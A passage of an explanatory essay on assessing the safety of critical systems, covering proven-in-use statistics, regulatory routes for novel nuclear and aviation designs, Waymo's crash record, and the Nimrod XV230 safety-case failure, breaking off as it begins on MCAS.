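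A clean record is much easier to get when failures come in clusters. If a system fails on 1% of demands and its failures are independent, it has about one chance in 23,000 of handling 1,000 demands in a row without failing. But if each failure has a 99% chance of leading straight to another, that chance rises to about 90%. The system still fails on 1% of demands in the long run, but its failures are bunched together, so most tests of that length miss them. Salako and Zhao found that even slight doubts about independence can greatly reduce the confidence that a clean record justifies.

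A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because a long enough run of successes will eventually lower their confidence. A good system with rare, independent failures should fail sooner or later, so a record that stays perfect for too long begins to fit clustered failures better. A record with a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. The paper also identifies cases in which assuming independence does no harm, so an assessor has to check each case.

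### Building confidence from small early exposures

The owner of a mine with a few self-driving trucks may only need to know that the trucks will probably get through next year safely, rather than their lifetime accident rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini built their 2022 proposal on this more modest aim. A few vehicles run for a while, and if nothing goes wrong, their record justifies somewhat more use, which adds to the record.

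In the simplest version the assessor supplies one number, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The trucks then complete a first period of use without an accident. For a further period *k* times as long, the chance of no accident is at least the smallest value of

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*^(1+*k*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*)

where *u* is the chance that a fault, if there is one, stayed hidden during the first period. This can be anything from 0 to 1, and the method takes the value that gives the worst result. A very frequent fault would already have shown itself, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden, so the worst case lies in between. With *P* = 90% and *k* = 5, it is a fault that had a 31% chance of appearing in the first period and has an 84% chance of appearing in the next. Even then, the chance of no accident is 94%.

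For 95% confidence over five times as much use as in the past, the assessor needs a *P* of 92%. A *P* of 82% is enough for the same amount of use as in the past, and 50% is enough for a fifth of that amount. The paper calls the amount of future use that an assessor can cover in this way the "confidence horizon".

The horizon is measured in vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. If the fleet stayed that size, the horizon would cover the next ten years. If ten new vehicles join every month, it covers only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

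Several conditions have to hold:

- Much as in the standards, the vehicles and their use must stay the same, but the authors allow a change if someone can show that it does not reduce safety.
- The early use must be representative, which is hard to achieve with a single test vehicle if the fleet will later operate in many regions.
- There must be no accidents at all, since a single one destroys the confidence built up so far.
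- Somebody must have good reason to believe in *P*. The authors think this is possible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for the complex machine-learning software of a car on public roads.

In a variant for ordinary cars, the assessor believes only that the accident rate is very low, but this variant works only for the early phase. Frequent software updates are an obstacle for these cars too. The method is therefore most useful for small fleets that do the same job year after year.

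The same three researchers also looked at how much risk the first users run. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an aircraft whose makers claim an accident probability of one in a billion per flight. Suppose that this claim has a 99% chance of being right, and that otherwise the probability could be as high as one in 1,000. The most that a passenger can then assume about the next flight is

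0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the safety argument is wrong. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, whereas halving the doubt would halve the bound. In a more pessimistic example from Strigini (2025), 10% of new airliner types turn out to have a risk of one in 100 per flight, and the bound is about one in 1,000. These inputs are illustrations and not measurements. The authors would like companies and regulators to collect data on how often accepted safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly.

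Accident-free flights gradually lower the bound. If the assessor is 80% confident in a claim of one in 100,000, about 1,000 such flights bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

### How can anyone know that airliners are so reliable?

Regulators certify airliners that nobody has tested for a billion hours. For software, they accept evidence that the developers followed good practice rather than a demonstrated failure rate. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend on digital controls in flight, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Airliners have still turned out to be extremely safe.

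In a 2017 article, the sociologist John Downer called this puzzle the aviation paradox. If tests and calculations cannot establish such low failure rates, how do manufacturers achieve them, and how can anyone know in advance that they have? He answered that the knowledge comes mostly from service. Airliners fly enormous numbers of hours, investigators study the accidents in detail, and manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new type is similar enough to its predecessors that much of what manufacturers learned from them still applies. He argued that nuclear reactors lack this advantage because there are too few of them, with too little shared experience.

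Littlewood and Strigini had considered a similar argument in 1993 and accepted part of it. They agreed that, in principle, a series of small improvements could make an ordinary product extremely reliable, if each was left in service long enough to build up a convincing record. They also agreed that only a very large amount of use could confirm such reliability. The drawback is that the people on the early flights take the risk before the evidence exists.

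Even if one aircraft type flies its whole lifetime of 100 million hours without a failure, that record supports a failure rate no lower than about three per 100 million hours. To support a rate of one per billion, assessors must add up the hours of many types, and this works only if the types are alike in the respects that matter. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity for software, and asked whether building an automatic landing system is even similar to building electronic flight controls. They also gave a rule for judging a development method by its results. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successful aircraft types, the next would still have a 4.5% chance of missing its target. By the reasoning of Bishop and colleagues, that doubt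 would account for nearly all of the risk on its first flights.

Small changes can also have large effects. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that was not designed to carry it. The problem is worse in software, where a minor edit can alter behaviour in conditions that seem unrelated to it. Changing a design slowly therefore helps only as far as engineers understand how the new part interacts with the old ones. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an accepted safety assessment can be. Versions of the 737 had carried passengers since the 1960s, but the earlier ones flew without MCAS.

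## What can replace a record of use when the technology is new?

Regulators often have to decide about a design before anyone has used it, and some have written rules for doing so. These rules allow broadly the same substitutes for a record of use: analysis, tests, experience with something similar, and monitoring after a cautious start. They are much vaguer about how much of this evidence is enough.

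### Rules for unproven designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear plants, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), state that equipment important to safety should preferably have a design already "proven in equivalent applications". For an unproven design, the agency accepts research, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or operating experience from other relevant applications. Whichever the designers choose, they must also test the feature as far as practicable before service, and it must be monitored afterwards to check that the plant behaves as expected.

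IAEA's draft guide *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* gives the example of a recombiner, a device that removes hydrogen from the air in a reactor building. Existing plants use qualified recombiners, but a new type of reactor might keep one permanently in a strong radiation field, which could slowly degrade it. The designers would then need extra radiation tests, and the operator might have to replace the device periodically. The guide also warns that when a technology is new, the vendor, the operator and the regulator may all lack the expertise for an independent review, and it recommends seeking advice from other organisations with related experience.

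The main US rule is section 50.43(e) of the nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Technical specifications* reproduces. It applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that use innovative means to perform their safety functions. The applicant has two options. The first is to demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or a combination, and to show that the features do not interfere with one another unacceptably. This option also requires enough data to check the analytical tools across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The second is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The legal definition in eCFR requires the prototype to resemble the standard design "in all features and size", so a small model does not qualify.

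Part 53, a newer licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). It keeps nearly the same choice of evidence, as eCFR's *Design requirements* shows.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a third option (NRC, 2026). An applicant could cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, together with successful testing of the authorised design. The applicant would have to address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. Under the executive order behind the proposal, the commission is not to revisit risks that the other department has already addressed. Two campaign groups, Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), object that this unlawfully changes the safety standard for approval. The option was still a proposal in July 2026, according to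 ExchangeMonitor's *NRC considers DOE- and Pentagon-authorized reactor pathway* (2026). Its soundness depends on whether the earlier review covered the risks that matter for a commercial plant. For example, a short demonstration, even if successful, does not show how a reactor's materials will age over decades.

### Special conditions and technology qualification

Aviation regulators can write new requirements for a single design. If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA issues "special conditions" for it. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to the ordinary rules, and the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets them. The method works only if the FAA recognises that a feature is novel and foresees how it can fail. For example, special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries did not prevent two of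 them from overheating in January 2013.

DNV GL's guide to qualifying new technology makes the search for novelty more systematic. Engineers break a system into parts and grade each part by how well people know the technology and the application.

| Experience with the application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
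| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A familiar boiler sensor in a school basement is in category 1, where ordinary methods are enough. The same sensor in a ship's engine room is in category 3 if nobody has used such sensors at sea. A camera that reads the water temperature from the flame is in category 3 even in the basement, and in category 4 on the ship. For every part above category 1, the engineers list the ways it could fail and plan tests or analyses for each.

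This grading directs effort to the parts that need it, but a grading error can hide a problem. If somebody puts the sensor in category 1 because it is an old product, nobody will ask what salt air does to it. The list of failure modes can also hide problems, because a test plan built from it covers only the failures someone thought of.

### A controlled development process

When software has no record of use, much of the safety argument usually rests on how it was developed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants evidence about the product, the development process actually followed, and the competence of the staff. The plant and the regulator should agree at the start of the project on what evidence the plant will produce and when. This prevents a developer from finishing the system and then assembling whatever evidence exists.

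A well-documented process can show that the developers took the known precautions against systematic faults. Concluding that the product is safe also requires assuming that these precautions leave few dangerous faults behind. In *DesCert*, a US-funded project on evidence for new software, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) point out that the activities many safety standards prescribe affect safety only indirectly. They describe a more direct alternative, which is to ask whether the developers captured what the system is meant to do, whether the design does it correctly, and whether anything extra in the system is harmless.

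A dangerous fault in a product that passed every check would count against the assumption. For example, certification did not catch the overflow in the 787's generator counters. A single case does not discredit a method with many successes, but a new technology may need a new method. Reviewing a program line by line makes sense for a boiler controller, but the flame camera might rely on a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a method by its past results, a method with none has only an even chance of success.

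### Testing before service

A long test can support a claim about the failure rate, within the statistical limits of a test of reasonable length. As with a record of use, the conditions must match the operational profile and the testers must notice every failure. Matching the profile is hard for a new technology because engineers normally learn it from use.

Suppose the flame camera's developers test it on 50 boilers for a winter, with clean lenses and a steady gas supply. The test may give an accurate failure rate for those conditions, but it does not cover a lens that has collected soot for three years. An accelerated ageing test could help if the developers know what ages the lens and can speed it up without changing the effect. The IAEA recommends rigorously examining the limits of such tests. In gas-cooled reactors, for instance, several impurities in the helium coolant shorten the life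 of heat exchangers, and engineers have found it hard to account for the corrosion they cause together.

After launch, the developers can compare the test results with how the cameras perform in service. If the cameras regularly encounter conditions that the test didn't include, or fail more often than it predicted, the original estimate no longer applies. Simulations also need to be checked against measurements, which is why the US nuclear rule requires data on the analytical tools as well as on the reactor.

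### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input that a program could receive, while a test covers only some of them. For the boiler sensor that stores its temperature in one byte, engineers could try to prove that the valve closes at every temperature above the limit. If their mathematical description included the size of the byte, the proof would fail at 256 degrees and reveal the fault before anyone installed the sensor.

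A proof shows that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings. It does not protect against an inadequate specification, which was the most common primary cause in HSE's analysis of incidents. Shankar and colleagues list other ways an argument based on proof can fail. For example, its tools may be untrustworthy, or its models may give the same term different meanings.

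Their project reduces some of these risks by labeling data with its meaning. Ordinary checks treat airspeed and ground speed as two numbers of the same type, so they would let a programmer use one in place of the other. With the labels, a tool can detect the mix-up. Reusing a tool across projects also gives people more chances to find its errors. If the tool wrongly approves any program, everyone who relies on it has a reason to re-examine their own proofs.

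Proof is harder to apply to machine learning because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian or a healthy flame looks like. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) deals with this by proving things about a different part of the system. It gives an example safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. One version of the robot has a learned image classifier and a separate collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one. If either detects an obstacle, a controller with explicit rules decides how to steer away.

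A program can explore the possible states of those rules and check that the robot always responds properly. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could also check the timing of the actual code, so they suggested a timer that stops the robot if the response takes too long. Although they made no safety claim for the image classifier, they concluded that nobody could yet build this version to the required standard, because the languages and tools were not ready.

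### Independent safeguards

The other version of the pond robot is much simpler and, in their view, possible today. Whiskers around the robot press small switches when they touch something, which cuts the power to the propellers. The learned software has no record of use, but it can be unpredictable, within limits, because the claim about collisions rests on switches and relays, which have a record of use and which engineers understand well.

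Relying on a simple guard works when the guard can recognise danger and the system has a safe state to go to. A robot drifting in a pond is fairly safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The guard also must not activate too often. Anderson and Dennis note that frequent activations would wear out its parts and tempt the operator to ignore or disable it, so the robot's main controls still need to be reasonably good.

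When designers rely on several safeguards, they usually assume that each will fail for its own reasons. Suppose the flame camera misses one overheating boiler in 100, and a mechanical cut-out also fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, both will happen in one case in 10,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also disables the cut-out, such as a bad repair, both will fail in about one case in 900. Engineers can look for shared power supplies, software and maintenance. A single event that disables two safeguards at once is enough to refute the assumption. The IAEA requires levels of protection to be independent "as far as is practicable", and does not accept the presence of other levels as a reason to run a plant with one missing.

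### Comparison with a reference system

The makers of a new system can try to show that it is at least as safe as an accepted one, instead of estimating how safe it is. European Union rules on railway risk assessment, adopted in 2013, allow this if the reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must also be similar to those of the new system. If the two systems differ, the railway has to show that the new one is still at least as safe.

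Comparing a new system with an old one saves work, because people have already found most of the old system's hazards. The comparison is valid as long as the new system adds no hazards of its own. A flame camera may pass every test the old probe had to pass and still mistake sunlight for a flame, which a probe cannot do. Engineers have to look separately for hazards that the old system does not have, because comparing the two systems on the old hazards will not reveal them.

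### Staged introduction

The remaining substitute is to start small and build the record of use. The IAEA suggests conservative limits on new equipment until experience justifies the reliability assumed in the safety assessment. The first unit may get extra inspections and monitoring, which can stop once the data meet set criteria. For the flame camera, this could mean trying it on ten boilers in empty buildings, with a caretaker checking the temperature by hand.

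A staged introduction limits how many people a fault can hurt before someone finds it. Early results support expansion if the early use resembles the later use, if faults cause minor trouble before they cause a disaster, and if someone with the authority to stop the introduction is watching. A fault that first appears after an expansion, in conditions the early stage did not include, shows the stages were too narrow. Some faults, like the overflow in the 787's generator counters, take longer to appear than a stage might last.

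### What the standards for machine learning expect from use

Road vehicles with learned components have their own standards, and these rely heavily on monitoring. ISO 21448 (2022) covers vehicles that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones by test driving and other methods. They can never be sure they have found them all, so the manufacturer must keep monitoring after launch and reassess the risk when new hazardous scenarios appear.

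UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain, including "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that test particular claims in the case. If the case claims that the car nearly always detects pedestrians at 50 metres, an indicator could count late detections. Too many of them would refute the claim even if the car had never hit anyone. Data from use can show that an argument is weak long before there are enough crashes for statistics.

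ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It requires developers to specify and check the training data, present a structured safety argument, and plan measures for when the system is in use. These measures matter because conditions can come to differ from the training data, as when a city introduces a new kind of scooter. Under all three standards, a large number of miles is not a complete safety argument, and use serves mainly to reveal where the original argument was wrong.

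### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, is the best-documented example of staged introduction. It tested with safety drivers, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and then expanded city by city. Its public safety data to the end of September 2025 covered 127 million driverless miles. The company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than for human drivers.

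Waymo's researchers compare the crashes that the company must report to the US road safety regulator with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for human drivers in the same areas. The human figures leave out motorways, where the driverless taxis had hardly operated, and give more weight to the streets where the taxis drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes regardless of fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this design in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That figure is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could be considerably smaller or larger. The evidence on ordinary injuries is much stronger because there are many more of them. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash reports.

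Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to compare deaths as reliably as injuries. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 25% chance of causing none. Waymo's record does include a fatal crash if fault is ignored, as it is in the injury comparison. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. The taxi was not to blame, but with so few events, counting or excluding one changes the result. The average rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads.

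One could infer a low death rate from the low injury rate, since crashes that injure people and crashes that kill them often have similar causes. This assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is about the same for the software as for human drivers. The ratio may well be lower, because the taxis do not speed and have no drunk drivers. But a software fault could also cause a rare, severe crash without a series of minor ones first, so the injury data would not reveal the fault beforehand. The mileage also combines several cities and many software versions, and the standards for "proven in use" would not allow these miles to be simply added together.

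Expansion can reveal dangerous behavior, as it did with Waymo's taxis in Austin, Texas. In the school year that began in August 2025, the city's school district counted at least 19 cases of the taxis illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software, but the district reported more cases after the update, and in December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The monitoring worked in the sense that the problem came to light without anyone being hurt. But by then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, and much of the evidence came from cameras on the district's own buses.

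## Why did the Nimrod safety case miss the fire hazard?

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, for more than 30 years before anyone started a safety case for it. The people responsible for the safety case worked on it from 2001 to 2005 and accepted the risk of fire around one hot-air pipe as tolerable. On 2 September 2006, fuel reached that pipe on Nimrod XV230. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

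The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes of the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

### How fuel could reach a hot pipe

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the sequence of events after XV230 refuelled from a tanker in flight. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a distress call, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

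Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry worked out the probable cause from photographs and recording equipment. Haddon-Cave agreed with its main findings in his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire started in a "dry bay", a compartment next to a fuel tank that is meant to stay free of fuel. A duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through this bay.

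Three design changes had brought fuel and heat together:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air for starting the engines.
- In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that drew its hot air from this duct. From then on the duct was routinely hot throughout a flight.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. If a tank near the front overfilled, a valve released the excess fuel outside the aircraft. The fuel could then run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals.

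Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from such an overflow, and that the next most likely source was a leak from a coupling between two fuel pipes. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel is indeed uncertain, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it. Either way, the safety case should have dealt with fuel entering a bay that contained a very hot duct.

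If the fuel came from an overflow, it's possible that nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that the valve and the duct would both have been working as designed. The fault was systematic, so an inspection for broken parts would not have found it.

### How the safety case was produced

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, in which its engineers listed the hazards and assessed them. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that looked after the aircraft, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft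 in September 2002, when the Nimrod one was already under way.

To find a hazard like the one on XV230, engineers have to consider each compartment together with its neighbours. An engineer who studies the fuel and hot-air systems separately sees a valve that correctly releases excess fuel and a sound duct. The valve was just in front of the dry bay, but the safety case did not identify the danger this created. People who worked with the Nimrod had already seen fuel leave the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. However, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a conference talk to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

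The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong:

| According to the safety case | On the actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in this area | The area had no such equipment |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
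| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone could have corrected the first three by looking at a Nimrod or asking a mechanic. Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the fourth. The RAF had 25 Nimrods in 1998. If all of them had flown day and night, they would have logged 219,000 hours a year, and at one leak per million hours the whole fleet would have had a leak about every four and a half years. (If the figure was meant for each coupling separately, the gap is smaller, but real aircraft also spend most of their time on the ground.)

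The safety case's most harmful error may have been counting on fire equipment that did not exist, because a reviewer who believes that a system will put out any fire has less reason to ask how one could start.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. The fire hazard from the cross-feed duct (H73) was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the company's engineers had written little more than that further work was needed.

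Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the work and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Both organisations that should have checked BAE Systems' work on H73 relied on its assurance that the job was done.

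The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said that a higher grade would have required further action. An explosion in flight would clearly be catastrophic, so the decision depended on its estimated likelihood. The available estimate for fuel leaks was far too low, and the safety case relied on protection that did not exist.

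### Why 30 years of flying did not show that the Nimrod was safe

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this carelessness on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way to document what they thought they already knew, so an open hazard looked to them like unfinished paperwork.

The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the formula for failure-free operation, 30 years without a catastrophic fire of this kind give 95% confidence only that the fleet will have one less often than every ten years, and only if the aircraft and their use have stayed the same. The last of the three design changes dated from about 1989, so the combination that destroyed XV230 was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. At the same confidence level, 12 years without such a fire show only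 that one will happen less often than every four years.

The RAF also flew its Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing their retirement because the replacement was late. Engineers could learn little from the early years of the record about how 30-year-old seals and insulation would hold up under this heavier use.

The RAF had already lost three Nimrods, one after bird strikes, one in a stall, and one that ditched after electrical and mechanical failures led to a fire that the crew could not put out. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave thought people had got used to them. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, he criticised managers for not monitoring the trend in leaks or analysing past failures of the ducts. A flight with a leak but no fire is easy to count as safe,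 but the leak shows that one of the two ingredients of a fire is present.

This record would not have met the standards for "proven in use". The design had changed, so the early flying hours came from a different version. The conditions of use had also changed, and nobody had analysed the failures properly.

### The burst duct on XV227

On 22 November 2004, a post-flight check of another Nimrod, XV227, found that part of the duct to the extra air-conditioning unit had failed. Corrosion had pitted and cracked the metal, according to a minister's 2007 answer to Parliament, which Da4orce reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod Information*. The RAF's inquiry recommended replacing these ducts throughout the fleet as soon as possible.

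An extract from the inquiry in *Nimrod Information* reports that escaping hot air had affected the front of the fuel tank next to the dry bay and ruined the seals of nearby couplings, which were leaking fuel. The air had also reached control cables and wiring. The RAF had no maintenance policy for the duct, so nobody had noticed the duct's corrosion, and no sensor would have warned the crew of escaping air.

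Leaking fuel and very hot air had met on a real aircraft, XV227, four months before the safety case was finished. This should have defeated the "improbable" rating. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that people treated such incidents as one-offs and did not consider what XV227 meant for the safety case. Haddon-Cave called the rupture a missed "wake up call".

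The recommended repair dealt with the corrosion that caused that failure, but it could not remove the hazard, because a new duct gets just as hot as an old one. A burst duct was probably not involved on XV230, since Haddon-Cave considered it much less likely than an overflow or an ordinary leak.

### Haddon-Cave's criticisms and the reforms

Haddon-Cave thought that many other military safety cases had similar defects. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom had never seen the aircraft. The consultants wrote long, obscure documents, partly to justify their fees, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they collected design documents from decades earlier and ignored the effects of age.

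He also objected that the writers of these documents set out to show that an aircraft was safe, as the customer wanted, instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked whether the writers had followed the process, but paid little attention to the substance. Once finished, a safety case tended to go unused. The Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

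He still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write short ones themselves, called "risk cases", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that reconstructing the safety case an old aircraft should have had during its development is counterproductive. The effort should go into finding its present hazards and deciding which to fix first.

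In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would carry out the reforms (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority began regulating military flying in April 2010 and issued new rules the following year.

Safety practice changed more slowly than the organisation did. The authority acknowledges in its manual that safety cases have too often collected evidence without a coherent argument to connect it. Equipment teams also often continued to run the safety cases, although the people who operate an aircraft are supposed to be closely involved.

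In 2016 the RAF grounded its whole fleet of Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found electrical faults, so this time it did stop flying in response to a warning. But Aerossurance reports that speakers at a seminar the next year discussed poor maintenance of the Sentry's wiring and its continued use of an insulation material that had helped spread a fatal airliner fire in 1998.

### Did the review blame the right people?

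The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists the ten people Haddon-Cave named: five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Two of them, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, had run the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the ministry that supported equipment in service. After a defence review in 1998, it had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave argued that the cuts and constant reorganisation distracted people from safety while the Nimrod safety case was being written. The organisation's business plan for 2003 listed 12 top-level risks, none of them about safety.

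He contrasted this with the 1990s, which he called a "high-water mark" for the ministry's system of keeping aircraft safe to fly. Several critics reply that the decline had started years earlier, and that he therefore blamed the wrong officers.

James Jones is a former Nimrod engineering officer who advised the victims' families. His article *Nimrod safety problems revealed in reluctantly released MoD report* (2011) relied mainly on two internal RAF reviews, one of the Chinook helicopter from 1992 and one of the Nimrod from July 1998. The Nimrod review listed 11 hazards that needed urgent attention and 47 lesser concerns, including staff shortages, corrosion and outdated inspection procedures. Officials at the time dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry claimed for a while that it could not find the review, and had only recently released it when Jones's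 article appeared.

The website Military Airworthiness, which presents David Hill's books, dates the decline even earlier. Its page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces it to an RAF policy of 1987. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* adds that the airworthiness budget was cut by 28% three times in a row from 1991, which would have left about 37% of the original sum.

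The critics are largely right about when the problems began. The 1998 review described shortages that already existed, so later savings cannot have caused them. Haddon-Cave knew the review well and called its warnings prescient, but he treated it mainly as a forecast. The claims about 1987 and the three budget cuts have less support because they rest mostly on the website's own account of official papers. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Haddon-Cave admired the clear lines of responsibility in the 1990s, such as a rule that prevented successive gaps in the chain of qualified engineers, but an organisation with a well-designed chain of command can still be short of money and staff.

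An earlier start does much less to clear the people Haddon-Cave named. Whatever happened in 1987, BAE Systems concealed the number of open hazards in 2004, and QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read. Baber has a better defence because, according to the website, the rules required a continuous safety case task, but he inherited none and did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. His team still rated hazard H73 as tolerable.

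Cowan and Pledger inherited problems, but Haddon-Cave criticised Pledger for his own decision to speed up the savings without any sign that he had considered how to protect safety. Pledger told the review that he had "no idea" whether the targets were achievable. The website's complaint that those named had no right of reply is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Pledger and Baber gave to the review, although giving evidence is not the same as answering the final criticisms. The list of people responsible should probably have included some who served in the 1990s.

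The earlier history also weakens Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, because someone would still have had to act on it. Jones reports that a Nimrod caught fire in 1995 and its alloy hydraulic couplings melted. The board of inquiry recommended steel couplings, but the RAF did not fit them because of the cost. He says the same kind of coupling melted on XV230, after which the crew lost control.

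## Why did the safety assessment of MCAS pass a dangerous design?

Boeing's engineers analysed the failure that later destroyed two 737 MAX airliners, whereas nobody working on the Nimrod safety case showed that the fire hazard was under control. The engineers considered what would happen if a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when it should not, and concluded that the pilots would notice and correct it within seconds.

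On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Both times, false readings from a single sensor had activated MCAS.

### What MCAS did and why the MAX needed it

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger, more efficient engines. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

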